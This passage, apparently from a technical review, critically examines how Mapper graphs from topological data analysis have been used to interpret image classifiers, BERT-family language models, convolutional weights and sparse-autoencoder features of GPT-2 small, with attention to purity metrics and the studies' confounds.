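Purvine and colleagues also added random noise to every pixel and rebuilt the graphs of the last layer. The graphs barely change when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. As the noise grows, the arms become less distinct and the classes mix. They note that this fits the intuition that noise lowers accuracy, but they don't compare the graphs with measured accuracy at each noise level.

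Branches last longest as noise increases when the cloud contains the five positions with the most foreground in each image. At a noise standard deviation of 0.3, they are still clear in that graph but have faded in the graphs from full sampling and from a single foreground position. Purvine and colleagues suggest that the five-position sample may be more robust to noise.

The sampling rule may also produce single-label clusters. DBSCAN needed five vectors to start a cluster in these graphs, and the rule takes exactly five from each image. If those five are close together, as vectors from overlapping patches often are, one photograph can form a cluster on its own, which will have a single label whatever the network has learned. Reporting the number of different photographs in each node would show how often this happens.

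To test whether the star depends on ResNet-18 or CIFAR-10, Purvine and colleagues built graphs for four pre-trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and AlexNet. The networks have between 6.6 million and 61.1 million parameters. Each network's point cloud came from 13,000 images, 1,300 from each of ten classes. The graphs of all four last layers show similar branches between classes.

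The replication makes it unlikely that the star is specific to one architecture, but it covers only the last layer, so it doesn't show whether classes separate gradually in the other networks. It also uses only 10 of the 1,000 classes these networks can recognize. Many images from the other classes would lie between the chosen ones, and including them could fill the gaps between the star's arms.

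All the CIFAR-10 graphs come from one trained network. Purvine and colleagues cite a separate experiment as evidence that the structure doesn't depend on the training run. They used persistent homology to compare the layers of 100 ResNet-18 networks that started from different random weights. The pattern of differences between layers was nearly the same within one network as between two, with an average correlation of about 0.91.

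This result can't show that the arms of the Mapper graph recur, because homology doesn't detect branches. The experiment also used different vectors, the longest one from each of 1,000 test images. Building the Mapper graph for several of the 100 networks would test directly whether the arms recur.

### Measuring purity

Judging separation from pie charts is subjective, so Purvine and colleagues define three scores. If node i contains vectors from cᵢ different classes, its node-wise purity is

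αᵢ = 1/cᵢ

The point-wise purity of a vector x is the average over the n_x nodes that contain it:

β_x = (1/n_x) Σ αᵢ

The class-wise purity of class k is the average over its N_k vectors:

γ_k = (1/N_k) Σ β_x

For example, if a deer image's activation vector belongs to one node with only deer and another with deer and horses, its point-wise purity is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

By these scores, the graphs become purer in deeper layers under every sampling rule tested. The sampling rule affects purity less than depth does. The five-position foreground sample tends to score slightly higher and random sampling lower, though clusters formed by single photographs could contribute to that gap.

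The formula's weakness is that it counts the classes in a node but ignores how many vectors each class has. A node of 999 deer and one horse scores 0.5, the same as a node of 500 deer and 500 horses. The lone horse also gets 0.5 from its node, so its point-wise score doesn't show that every other vector there is a deer.

Averaging can also give very different graphs similar scores. Suppose that half the deer vectors lie in nodes with only deer and the other half lie in nodes with all ten classes. The class-wise purity is then 0.55. If every deer vector instead lies in a node that contains deer and a single horse vector, the score is 0.5, although the separation is almost perfect. The highest class-wise purity that Purvine and colleagues observed was a little under 0.6, and we can't tell from that number alone which kind of graph produced it.

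Zhou and colleagues used a different score, which Ballester and colleagues give as

purity = 1 − H(Dᵢ)/H(D)

Here Dᵢ is the distribution of labels in node i, D is the uniform distribution over the classes, and H is Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the labels agree and highest when they are evenly spread. This score accounts for the proportions of the labels. The table compares the two formulas for ten classes, and its last two rows give the average score when the labels are random.

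| Vectors in the node | 1/c | Entropy purity |
|---|---|---|
| 999 deer, 1 horse | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| 500 deer, 500 horses | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100 from each of ten classes | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 with random labels | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 50 with random labels | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The entropy score handles the stray horse well, but it is even more sensitive to node size. A node of five vectors can't contain more than five classes, so it scores at least 0.30 on entropy even if every label is different. Anything that makes nodes smaller, such as more intervals or a smaller ε, will raise both scores even if the network stays the same.

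Purvine and colleagues kept the number of intervals fixed but chose a new ε for each layer, so part of the rise in purity with depth could come from changes in node size. A simple correction is to shuffle the class labels among the vectors, recompute the purity on the same graph, and report how far the real score exceeds the shuffled one. When a cloud has several vectors from each image, the shuffle should assign labels by image, so that all vectors from the same image still share a label.

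### Networks trained against attacks

A deliberate change that a person would hardly notice can make a network misclassify an image. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by including such altered images in the training data. Zhou and colleagues used Mapper graphs to study activation vectors during this training and found that stronger attacks make the inputs harder to distinguish in activation space.

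Ballester and colleagues describe two experiments, each on one of a network's deepest layers. The first used a simple fully connected network and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Without adversarial training, the nodes with no dominant label lay at the boundaries between digits. As the attacks grew stronger, more nodes consisted mostly of misclassified inputs. The second used a ResNet-18 that overfitted its training data, CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks were associated with lower test accuracy and lower average node purity, weighted by node size.

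The link between purity and accuracy is not very surprising so close to the output. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the cat's vector probably lies among those of dogs, so the same error lowers both purity and accuracy. The graph is more useful if it helps locate vulnerable inputs. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this idea by refining the adversarially trained networks with misclassified inputs picked from low-accuracy nodes.

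According to Ballester and colleagues, the refinement improved the digit network's accuracy only slightly and had no effect on the ResNet-18. Even the small gain should be compared with the gain from refining on randomly chosen misclassified inputs, which a developer can find from the network's predictions without building a graph.

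## What Mapper graphs of language models show

A cluster of token vectors is easier to interpret than a cluster of image patches, because each vector comes with a word and the sentence around it. But every occurrence of "water" in a text starts from the same vocabulary entry, so the vectors for "water" tend to lie close together whatever the model has learned about water. A Mapper graph is therefore more informative when it separates one word's vectors by meaning, or groups different words with the same role, than when it shows a separate cluster for each word.

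Most of the evidence comes from four studies. Bei Wang, who also worked on the main image studies, is an author of three, and a group in Reims carried out the fourth. All the models are encoders, so each token's vector can draw on the words before and after it.

### Branches in BERT before fine-tuning

For *TopoAct*, Rathore and colleagues ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 4,780 English sentences and built graphs of the tokens in every layer. They describe six branching structures.

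| Layer | Where the branch starts | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | General adjectives | Size ("bigger", "largest") or goodness ("better", "best") |
| 9 | Prepositions | Time or place, with "in" on both arms |
| 9 | "After", "when" and similar words | Two kinds of use that the researchers find hard to characterize |
| 9 | Words connected with water | The sea, cooking or the weather |
| 9 | Art, museums and exhibitions | "Portrait" and "painting", or "shot" and "photo" |
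| 12 | "Me" and "my" | "Me" on one arm, "my" on the other |

The preposition branch is the most convincing because the word "in" appears on both arms, so the difference between "in 1998" and "in London" must come from the surrounding words.

The pronoun branch is weaker evidence, since "me" and "my" are different words and could separate for that reason alone. However, in "I was riding on me bike", where "me" is dialect for "my", BERT's vector for "me" lies on the "my" arm. This suggests that the split reflects more than the words themselves, as Rathore and colleagues conclude, but the example is only one token.

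The adjective branch requires even less processing by the model, since older methods that give each word the same vector in every context also place words with similar meanings together. Layer 3 is close to the vocabulary embeddings, so the branch may have been present before BERT took any context into account. The split between "after" and "when" has a similar problem. Rathore and colleagues point out that "when" can introduce an explanation as well as a time, but unless the same word appears on both arms, the branch may only separate the two words.

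Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had already reported in 2019 that BERT represents syntax in its earlier layers and how phrases combine in its later ones. Other work from that year found word-level information in the lower layers and sentence-level information in the higher ones. Rathore and colleagues say their graphs confirm and extend these results. However, their comparison between layers relies on a few examples, and the adjective graph uses cosine distance while the preposition graph uses Euclidean distance. Part of the difference between layers 3 and 9 could come from using different distance measures.

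The linguistic interpretation relies on one expert, Vivek Srikumar, who was surprised that BERT made such distinctions without fine-tuning. He belongs to a project that classifies prepositions by meaning, and Rathore and colleagues write that the time–place branch resembles the project's hierarchy. His work on the project qualifies him to recognise this pattern but also makes him more likely to see it. Nobody labelled the tokens without knowing which arm they came from, and the researchers don't say how many branches matched no linguistic category. A simple check would be to count how many time and place uses of "in" fall on each arm, which would require a corpus in which people had already labelled the prepositions.

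### How the graphs change during fine-tuning

*TopoBERT* (Rathore, Zhou, Srikumar and colleagues, 2023) used a corpus of this kind to study fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a large amount of general text and trains it briefly on one task.

In two of their tasks, the model classifies prepositions, either by the role the phrase plays in its sentence or by the preposition's more general function. In a third, it identifies the grammatical relation between two words. For that task they joined the two words' vectors end to end, which gave 1,536 numbers per pair for BERT-base. They compared BERT-base (110.1 million parameters), RoBERTa-base (125 million), and BERT-Tiny (4.4 million).

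Mapper graphs were built from versions of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base saved after every five updates, with 32 examples per update. By default, the filter was the norm, with 50 intervals, 50% overlap and a minPts of 3.

Before fine-tuning, the graphs of layers 9 and 12 in BERT-base each consist of one large chain with mixed role labels, plus some isolated nodes. After 176 updates, they consist of separate chains, mostly with one label each. The graph of layer 1 hardly changes. Rathore and colleagues measured the change by matching the tokens and nodes of each graph as closely as possible with those of the graph before fine-tuning and computing the remaining difference. This difference grew quickly at first, then levelled off, and was larger in the later layers.

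These results mostly confirm earlier work. Kovaleva and colleagues had found that fine-tuning changes BERT's attention weights most in the higher layers. Zhou and Srikumar had shown, without using Mapper, that fine-tuning moves vectors with the same label closer together and vectors with different labels farther apart.

Node purity, measured by the entropy formula described earlier, also rises in layers 9 and 12 but not in layer 1. Small nodes inflate this score even more than in the image studies because the role task has 41 labels. For example, a node with three tokens, each with a different label, still scores 1 − log 3/log 41, or about 0.70. The separate single-label chains suggest that the labels became better sorted, but part of the rise could come from smaller nodes.

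### Does purity predict accuracy?

Rathore and colleagues report that average node purity rises with the model's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. Across the saved versions of BERT-base, the correlation reaches 0.930 in layer 9. They suggest that this layer may capture the structures most useful for predicting preposition roles.

Both quantities rise early in training and then level off, so they could correlate highly even if they were otherwise unrelated. For example, the curves 1 − e^(−t/10) and 1 − e^(−t/20), sampled every five updates from 0 to 175, have a correlation of 0.95, although one rises half as fast as the other. A better test would compare many separately trained models at the end of fine-tuning to see whether the models with the purest graphs are also the most accurate.

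In another experiment, *TopoBERT* uses node purity to predict whether the model will classify individual validation examples correctly. It finds the training vector nearest to each validation vector and predicts "correct" if the purity of that training vector's node is above a threshold. Always predicting "correct" would be right nearly 80% of the time, because that is the model's accuracy on these examples. At layer 9, predictions of "correct" based on purity are right more often than that at every stage of fine-tuning, though they miss some of the examples the model classifies correctly.

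This is more useful than the correlation because it separates examples within one version of the model. But the comparison leaves out the model's own probability for its answer and the mix of labels among the ten nearest training vectors. Either may predict the model's errors just as well without a graph.

### Finding out what a model confuses

The graphs may be most useful for finding related errors. At layer 9, after 50 updates, one chain in BERT-base contains prepositions labelled "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme". The sentences are all about money, and this shared topic seems to obscure the differences between roles. A table of the model's errors would show which labels it confuses, but a developer would still have to read the sentences, which the chain groups together, to notice the topic.

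In another example, the model misclassifies a validation token, "on", as "Circumstance" when its label is "Topic". The token lies nearest to a chain of training tokens labelled "Circumstance". Every token in that part of the graph is "on", which suggests that the vectors depend too much on the word and too little on its context.

Rathore and colleagues also describe a distinction missing from the training labels. In a graph of RoBERTa-base, every token in one chain is "as" with the label "Identity". One end has phrases that start the sentence, and the other has phrases that come later. The researchers interpret this as a linguistic subcategory that the model has picked up by itself. However, RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for "As" and "as", so capitalization alone could separate the two ends. Lowercasing all the text and rebuilding the graph would test this.

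Five language-processing researchers tried the tool after a one-hour tutorial. They found it easy to use and suggested applications such as finding annotation errors and choosing new training examples. The study collected their opinions and did not measure whether the graphs helped them find more errors.

### When people disagree about the label

The preposition studies assume that each token has a correct label. Rair and colleagues instead chose tweets whose correct label is often in doubt. Their dataset contains 10,753 tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice, and a tweet counts as offensive if most of five annotators judged it offensive.

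RoBERTa-Large adds a marker at the start of each text, and its classifier uses only the marker's final-layer vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Rair and colleagues represented each tweet by this vector, clustered the tweets by cosine distance, and allowed clusters as small as two tweets. The last three columns of the table are averages over the six filters described earlier, and the purity threshold is 90%.

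| Annotators who agreed | Test tweets | Model accuracy | Components pure in predictions | Components pure in true labels | Majority prediction matches majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 856 | 61.5% | 98.0% | 31.5% | 77.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 909 | 82.2% | 98.0% | 54.8% | 94.1% |
| All 5 | 1,292 | 95.4% | 99.5% | 81.8% | 97.1% |

Rair and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning sorts even disputed tweets into regions where the model confidently gives a single answer. They see the gap between the two purity columns as a hidden tension between the model's confidence and the uncertainty of the labels.

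But high prediction purity is what we should expect this close to the output. Suppose for simplicity that the classifier computes a score g(x) = w·x + b and predicts "offensive" when the score is positive. For two vectors x and y at distance d,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ ‖w‖·d

So if |g(x)| is greater than ‖w‖·d, every vector within distance d of x gets the same prediction as x. Training pushes most scores far from zero, so most tweets have the same prediction as their neighbours. RoBERTa's classifier has an extra layer before the score, but a small enough change in the vector still changes the score only slightly. Clusters of nearby vectors will therefore mostly contain one prediction, even if the tweets have nothing else in common.

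The random filters support this explanation. Between 94.4% and 100% of their components are pure in predictions, so the result hardly depends on how Mapper slices the data.

The drop in true-label purity mostly reflects the model's error rate. If the model predicts "offensive" for every tweet in a component, the share with the true label "offensive" is the model's accuracy in that component. With two classes, such a component passes the 90% threshold only if the model is right on more than 90% of its tweets or wrong on more than 90%. A model with 61.5% accuracy can't have many large components like that.

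Small components can have a single true label by chance. If errors fall at random and accuracy is 61.5%, this happens for about 53% of components with two tweets and about 10% of those with five. Without the component sizes, it is hard to tell whether the 31.5% in the table includes any large groups that the model handles well.

BERT-Base, a smaller model, is within about two percentage points of RoBERTa-Large in accuracy at every level of agreement, but only 54% to 69% of its components are pure in predictions. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the range is 63% to 67%. Rair and colleagues write that the other models also have near-perfect prediction purity, which these figures contradict. Components near the output are likely to be pure, but a single chain of overlapping clusters that crosses the decision boundary can join many offensive and non-offensive predictions into one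 mixed component. Each component counts equally whatever its size, so if BERT-Base's graphs have few components, several mixed ones could greatly lower the percentage. The number and size of each model's components would help explain the difference.

### Do separate components mean separate decision regions?

Rair and colleagues also infer that the model divides each class into several "non-convex" regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Their graphs contain several separate components for each class, but a gap between two components only means that no chain of overlapping clusters from DBSCAN or HDBSCAN connects them. It doesn't show that the model would classify a tweet in the gap differently.

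A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, so the region for each class is always convex, even if the data on one side fall into ten separate clumps. RoBERTa's classifier isn't exactly linear, so its regions could be non-convex. Testing this would mean running the classifier on points along the line between two components of the same class, which requires no graph.

Among the tweets on which only three annotators agreed, one component of the graph changes gradually from non-offensive to offensive predictions, with a small mixed area in between. This component is an exception to the general result and may be the most informative part of the graph, because it gives an analyst a short list of tweets near the boundary. The analyst could then read those tweets to check whether the model's answer changes with their content or with something superficial, such as a particular word.

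### Automatic explanations

Reading the sentences behind every node takes a long time, so Yan and colleagues built Explainable Mapper. In this system, a large language model drafts explanations of five kinds of graph element, and a person checks them.

| Element | What it is | What the explanation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Node | One cluster of tokens | What the tokens and their contexts share |
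| Edge | A link between two overlapping clusters | What changes from one cluster to the other |
| Path | The shortest route between two nodes | How word use shifts along the route |
| Component | A connected piece of the graph | A broader theme |
| Trajectory | A series of sentences, each slightly different from the last, that leads from one node to another | Which changes of wording move a token's vector |

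Yan and colleagues leave out loops because small ones can be artefacts. They introduced edges and trajectories as objects of study, while earlier work had examined the other three.

The system's two "agents" are each a fixed set of instructions for a language model, and neither plans or makes decisions independently. The study of fine-tuned BERT used GPT-4o as the language model. The explanation agent receives the tokens and sentences in an element and writes a short description with three keywords. It can also compare two elements of the same kind.

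The verification agent then tests whether the description stays much the same when the sentences change slightly. For a node, it works as follows:

1. Generate five variants of each sentence by changing one word but keeping the word under study.
2. Run the original model on the variants and collect the new vectors for that word.
3. Keep a variant only if its vector's average distance to the node's original vectors is below the average distance between pairs of those vectors.
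4. Write a new explanation from the variants that remain.
5. Convert both explanations into vectors with MiniLM, a small language model, and report their cosine similarity as a consistency score.

Trajectories have no automatic check. A user has to inspect the intermediate sentences and see where they fall in the graph.

### What the explanations found

Yan and colleagues studied five models: BERT-base, BERT-Tiny, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ModernBERT, a more recent encoder with 22 layers. Their first data set has 4,282 prepositions with 41 role labels, from the corpus that *TopoBERT* used. The second has 27,504 tokens from 2,252 sentences of country descriptions in the *CIA World Factbook*, with very common words removed.

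In BERT-base fine-tuned on preposition roles, layer 1 mixes the different uses of "since". In layer 6, a path connects the uses that mean "because" with those that mean "from that time on". By layer 12, the uses are split among three components, where they join other words with the same labels. The training required this separation in the last layer, so the path in layer 6 is more interesting. It suggests that the model's distinction is still gradual there, although the path would need to appear at other settings to support this.

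The final layer depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on roles and on the more general functions. In the role graph, "my" is spread over many components, with labels such as family relationships, membership of an organization and personal experience, while in the function graph every "my" falls into one of two components. Both graphs use the same sentences, so the components reflect the categories that people chose for training rather than a fixed set of meanings in BERT.

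The models also treat "from" differently. BERT-Tiny mixes "from" a place with "from" a person, while RoBERTa separates the two uses. DeBERTa and BERT-base group "from" a person with possessive words such as "my" and "their". Yan and colleagues attribute BERT-Tiny's mixed components to its small size, which agrees with the mixed chains that *TopoBERT* found in its graph.

Yan and colleagues also compared BERT-base and ModernBERT on the *Factbook* text, without fine-tuning either model on these labels. The Mapper graph of BERT-base's last layer has several medium-sized components, including one for "economy", "economic" and "GDP". ModernBERT's graph instead has one large component that also includes "tourism" and "agriculture". They suggest that ModernBERT may capture broader relations between subjects, which would fit its reputation for handling context well.

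Another possible explanation is how ε was set. For each layer, it is the median distance from a token to its fifth-nearest neighbour, which adjusts for the overall scale of the vectors but not for how evenly they are spread. If ModernBERT's vectors are more evenly spread, DBSCAN can join more of them at that distance without any difference in how the model understands economics. Because ε is a median, half of the tokens also have fewer than five others within ε, even before Mapper cuts the cloud into slices, so DBSCAN may discard many of the less common uses.

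In Yan and colleagues' study of "world", the ordinary noun is separate from uses in names such as "World War" in layer 1 of both models. In layer 22 of ModernBERT, a path joins the two. They describe a general pattern in which different grammatical uses of a word start apart and later merge. But capitalization may again explain the early separation, because a model with a case-sensitive vocabulary starts "world" and "World" from different entries, whatever their grammatical use.

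### Testing the explanation is not testing the graph

The verification agent never rebuilds the graph with a different ε, number of intervals or sample of text. It also discards variants whose vectors move too far from the node, which are the ones that could show that a cluster is fragile. A node could lose most of its variants and still get a high consistency score from the few that remain. Reporting the share of variants discarded for each node would give a rough measure of its stability.

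The rule for keeping variants also favours typical examples. Averaged over all members of a node, a member's mean distance to the others equals the node's average pairwise distance, so the more outlying members would fail the test themselves. Those outlying members may be the most useful for understanding how one cluster leads into the next.

The score also does not show that an explanation is right. The same language model writes both descriptions from nearly identical sentences, so it can make the same mistake twice. Vague descriptions score especially well, because one like "words used in various economic contexts" fits the variants as easily as the originals. Yan and colleagues say that the score measures robustness rather than correctness, and they recommend asking for a new explanation when the score is low.

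A stricter test could hide some of the node's tokens before the agent writes its explanation. Another reader, human or machine, would then use the explanation to pick out the hidden tokens from a mixture that includes tokens from neighbouring nodes. A vague explanation would fail because it fits the neighbours too. A perfect result would show only that the explanation describes the cluster, which could still disappear at a different ε.

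Trajectories have the same limitation, and it is easier to see. In one example, GPT-4o writes 13 sentences that lead from "about" meaning "approximately" to "about" introducing the cause of a feeling. The word's vector passes through three separate components. These components share no data points and the sentences between them are artificial, so the line the system draws between them doesn't mean that Mapper found a connection. The trajectory does show which edits change the vector, such as replacing "some thoughts" with "doubts", but a researcher could learn this from the vectors alone.

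### The study with six experts

Yan and colleagues tested the system with a master's student, three PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers, none of whom had used Mapper before. In 90-minute sessions, the participants explored graphs of BERT-base on the *Factbook* text and used the agents to interpret part of a graph in 26 cases.

In 13 cases, something in the graph drew the expert's attention, such as its shape or the pie charts on its nodes. The experts found six more cases through an ordinary two-dimensional plot, five by searching for a word and two through the automatic keywords. Yan and colleagues report that the experts accepted the explanation in 19 cases, rejected it in three and were undecided in two. The other two cases have no recorded judgement.

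The 73% acceptance rate is hard to interpret because the study has no comparison for it. In about half of the cases, the experts had no clear idea of their own before they read the explanation. (The published counts for this question are 7, 7 and 13, which add up to 27 rather than 26.) One expert couldn't see what connected "continue", "remain" and "account", but then accepted the agent's suggestion that the words were verbs for ongoing states in an economic context. People can often find support for a plausible description once they have read it. The study could have checked for this by including explanations of random groups of tokens and counting how often the experts accepted them.

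As a counterexample, the same expert compared two components containing the word "resource". He thought one concerned island countries and the other mainland ones, but the agent described the first as "abundance or lack" and the second as "scarcity", with a consistency score of 0.92. He found the distinction meaningless and the score misleading. The system still helped by leading him back to the sentences, where he found island countries in the second component too, so his own explanation was also incomplete.

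The experts liked the speed of the summaries, and one said she would skip any explanation with a very low score. Several found the text too general or too long. The study provides little evidence about trajectories because the researchers only demonstrated them, as they were hard to use in the time available. It also provides little evidence about prepositions because the researchers had removed very common words after a trial with three users.

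### From encoders to decoders

The largest model in these four studies is RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters. None of the studies examines a decoder-only model, the type behind most current chatbots. Most of the researchers who tried *TopoBERT* asked for support for GPT-type models, and Yan and colleagues leave decoder-only models to future work. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tracks topological features through the layers of language models, but uses persistent homology rather than Mapper.

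The encoder results may not hold for decoders, where a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. A decoder computes the vector for "in" without using the "1998" or "London" that follows, so a branch between time and place could appear only if the earlier words already suggest which is coming. The vector at the end of the phrase might work better, because it can draw on the whole phrase.

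Yan and colleagues note that the verification agent would also need to change. In a decoder, replacing a word after the one under study doesn't change the studied word's vector, so such a variant adds nothing to the test. The system would have to change earlier words or use a vector from later in the sentence.

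## Mapper graphs of learned features and weights

In the graphs of image classifiers and language models described so far, each point stands for an image patch, a token or a tweet that the network processed. Mapper can also run on parts of the network itself, with each point standing for a small set of weights or a direction that a second model has learned from the activation vectors. Each of these weight sets or directions acts as a detector for one pattern.

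In a Mapper graph of learned features or weights, a cluster suggests that the network has several near-copies of one detector. A loop suggests that the detectors cover a family of patterns that changes gradually and returns to its start, even if no data set has inputs for every part of the loop. Node size reflects the number of detectors, not how often the network uses them.

### Edge detectors on a circle

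Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, made graphs of convolutional weights. A kernel has one grid of weights for each channel of the previous layer. They treated each 3 × 3 grid as a point with nine coordinates, subtracted its average and scaled it to remove differences in strength.

For the first graph, they trained 100 small networks on the MNIST digits. Each network had 64 grids in its first layer, which gave 6,400 points. They kept the 1,920 points (30%) with the shortest distance to their 200th-nearest neighbour. The two filters were the coordinates along the first two principal directions, with 30 intervals each and 67% overlap.

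The graph is a ring, and the average weights at successive places around it look like an edge between dark and light that slowly turns. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson call this the primary circle. To write down its ideal form, number the columns of the grid x = −1, 0, 1 and the rows y = −1, 0, 1, and give each cell the weight

w(x, y) = x cos θ + y sin θ

At θ = 0°, the three columns hold −1, 0 and 1, which detects a vertical edge. At 90°, the three rows hold those values, which detects a horizontal edge. These two patterns are perpendicular vectors of length √6, so the nine weights trace an exact circle as θ goes from 0° to 360°. Half a turn swaps the light and dark sides of the edge, so the pattern repeats only after a full turn.

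The usual loop formula doesn't help here because two filters with 67% overlap fill the graph with small triangles. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson instead checked the ring with persistent homology and found one loop that lasts over a wide range of distances. The weights also change in a clear order around the ring. Both facts make this loop much better supported than the rings of dog and bird parts in InceptionV1.

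It describes only the most common grids, however, because 70% of the points were left out. A companion paper, *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson, 2018), calls this kind of selection crucial because a few outliers can make the graph useless. The selection can also change the shape. For networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 images, the densest 14% of the first-layer grids gave one persistent circle. With the densest 35% and a different neighbour count, two weaker circles also appeared, each crossing the primary circle at two points. If the 4 crossings are nodes and the 8 arcs between them are edges, there are 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 loops. Carlsson and colleagues had found the same three circles in patches of natural photographs in 2008.

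Most of these graphs also pool weights from dozens of networks, so a complete circle in the pooled weights doesn't mean that each network has one. In one CIFAR-10 network, though, the 2,048 grids of the second layer were enough to show the primary circle.

### How the circle forms and breaks up

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also followed 100 networks through the start of training on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. After 100 updates, the first-layer graph looked roughly random. A circle then formed and later broke up, and another began to appear in the second layer. They did not select the first-layer points by density here, so neither density selection nor Mapper alone can explain the first-layer circle.

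The timing is less certain. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson say the circle appears at 400 updates and breaks up at 500. In the companion paper, it is recognisable at 200 and begins to degrade at about 900. Most of these graphs are "carpets", the companion paper's term for the solid sheets of nodes that the two filters produce. The researchers look for a ring of large nodes within each sheet, and judging these rings by eye may explain the different timings.

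*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the second layer compensates for what the first has lost. Freezing the first layer while it still has its circle would test this. If the suggestion is right, the second layer should then be less likely to develop one.

*Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) combines weights from different moments in training into one point cloud. Each point is the list of weights coming into one neuron at one moment, so a layer with 100 neurons, recorded 50 times, gives 5,000 points. If all the neurons start with nearly the same weights, a branch in the Mapper graph shows where groups of them begin to learn different things.

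### Thirteen layers of VGG16

VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers, has enough weights to graph nearly every layer without combining weights from several networks. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson kept the densest 30% of the grids in most layers and 40% in layer 2. The LessWrong post shows these graphs and describes some of their patterns.

| Layer | Patterns among the densest grids |
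|---|---|
| 1 | No clear shape, with only 192 grids |
| 2 and 3 | The primary circle |
| 4 | The primary circle, plus patterns such as a horizontal line |
| 5 | The primary circle, plus a bullseye and two crossing lines |
| 6 to 12 | The primary circle, with more complex patterns in several layers |
| 13 | A different circle, which mixes edges, lines and other patterns |

Ballester and colleagues also report a dominant circle in every layer except the first and thirteenth. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson conclude that the graphs show "with precision" how higher layers encode more abstract patterns, as in the mammalian visual system.

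The weights can't support a claim that strong. A grid in layer 5 acts on the channels of layer 4, not on pixels. A bullseye there means the kernel responds when some earlier channel is active at one position and inactive around it, whatever that channel detects. Each kernel in layer 5 also adds up the results of 128 grids, while the graph treats every grid as a separate detector. In VGG19, a deeper network of the same family, the circle from layer 13 of VGG16 already dominates at layer 5, so the circle doesn't mark a fixed stage of abstraction.

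### Does the circle help a network?

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson tested whether the circle helps a network classify unfamiliar images. They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 28% with the first layer fixed to an ideal primary circle, 12% with it fixed to random weights, and 11% with ordinary training.

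They argue that a simple topological structure goes with better generalisation. But the ordinary network has the same design as the 100 networks whose first-layer weights form the ring, and it scored 11%, so learning an approximate circle is evidently not enough. The fixed layer may have helped because its edge detectors were cleaner, or because training could not adapt them to features specific to MNIST. Fixing the first layer to a few edge detectors, or to weights learned from another data set, would help show which explanation is right.

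In another test, adding the output of 64 ideal edge detectors to the input pixels made training about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN. This is a practical benefit, though edge detectors were standard in image processing long before Mapper graphs were used to study them.

### Features as an unordered list

Language models have no 3 × 3 grids that a person can view as small pictures. The LessWrong post says that raw weights or activations give limited insight there, and turns instead to features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

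x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i for this input. M may be in the tens of thousands or more, but only a few of the strengths are above zero for any one token. To find out what a feature detects, researchers read the text on which its strength is highest.

The order in which the features are numbered doesn't affect this sum, so the result is an unordered list. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review led by Apollo Research, that methods of this kind leave the geometry of the features unexplained. According to the post, a graph can supply the missing organisation. The directions already have a geometry, given by the distances between them, and the graph can make it visible for more features than anyone could read one at a time.

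The idea is to transpose the data table. In a table with one row per token and one column per feature, ordinary Mapper clusters the rows. *Geometry of Features in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a follow-up post, clusters the columns. Each node is then a set S of features, and the analyst can colour it by their average strength on a token x:

F(S) = (1/|S|) Σ fᵢ(x), summed over the features in S

The colours show which regions of the feature graph respond to a given text. The follow-up post demonstrates this colouring method on genes instead of tokens, with a graph of 1,500 genes coloured by their average activity in different groups of breast cancer patients.

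### The graphs of GPT-2 small

Both posts arrange SAE features that OpenAI made for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. In the first post, features along one stretch of the largest component respond first to phrases such as "attributed to" and "associated with", then to words such as "connect" and "belong", and finally to phrases such as "according to" and "listening to". The post interprets this as a move toward more explicit kinds of relationship.

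Grammar could explain the sequence equally well, since the first and last groups consist largely of a word followed by "to" or "with". A comment by Hansen under the post gives some reason to suspect this. He found a large group of features that depend on the previous token, and the automatic explanations had misinterpreted most of them.

The follow-up post describes a long arm with abstract ideas at one end, more active and definite terms in the middle, and named people and organisations at the other end. It acknowledges that the nodes also hold other groups of features. The middle node has features for sports and video games, and the node with the names has many for mathematics and programming. The trend from abstract to specific therefore depends on which features the writers picked from each node, and it might look weaker if a specificity rating were averaged over all the features in each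 node.

It is also unclear how closely these graphs follow Mapper. Both posts use Cobalt, a program from BluelightAI. The first post calls its method a variant of Mapper, while the follow-up says its GPT-2 examples use "a different methodology". The follow-up mentions rules that connect two groups if they are close on average, even if they share no points. Without the exact rule, readers can't assume that an edge in these graphs means that two groups share features.

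The posts promote a method in which their writers have a commercial interest. Carlsson replied to readers under the first post, and Zilliz's *Gunnar Carlsson* describes him as a co-founder of BluelightAI and an emeritus professor of mathematics at Stanford. Hansen writes for the company's blog. BluelightAI's *Graph Modeling for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents Cobalt as the company's main interpretability product and topological data analysis as the company's advantage over competitors. Its demonstration, which groups an image generator's failures, uses synthetic data.

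### Starting from chosen concepts

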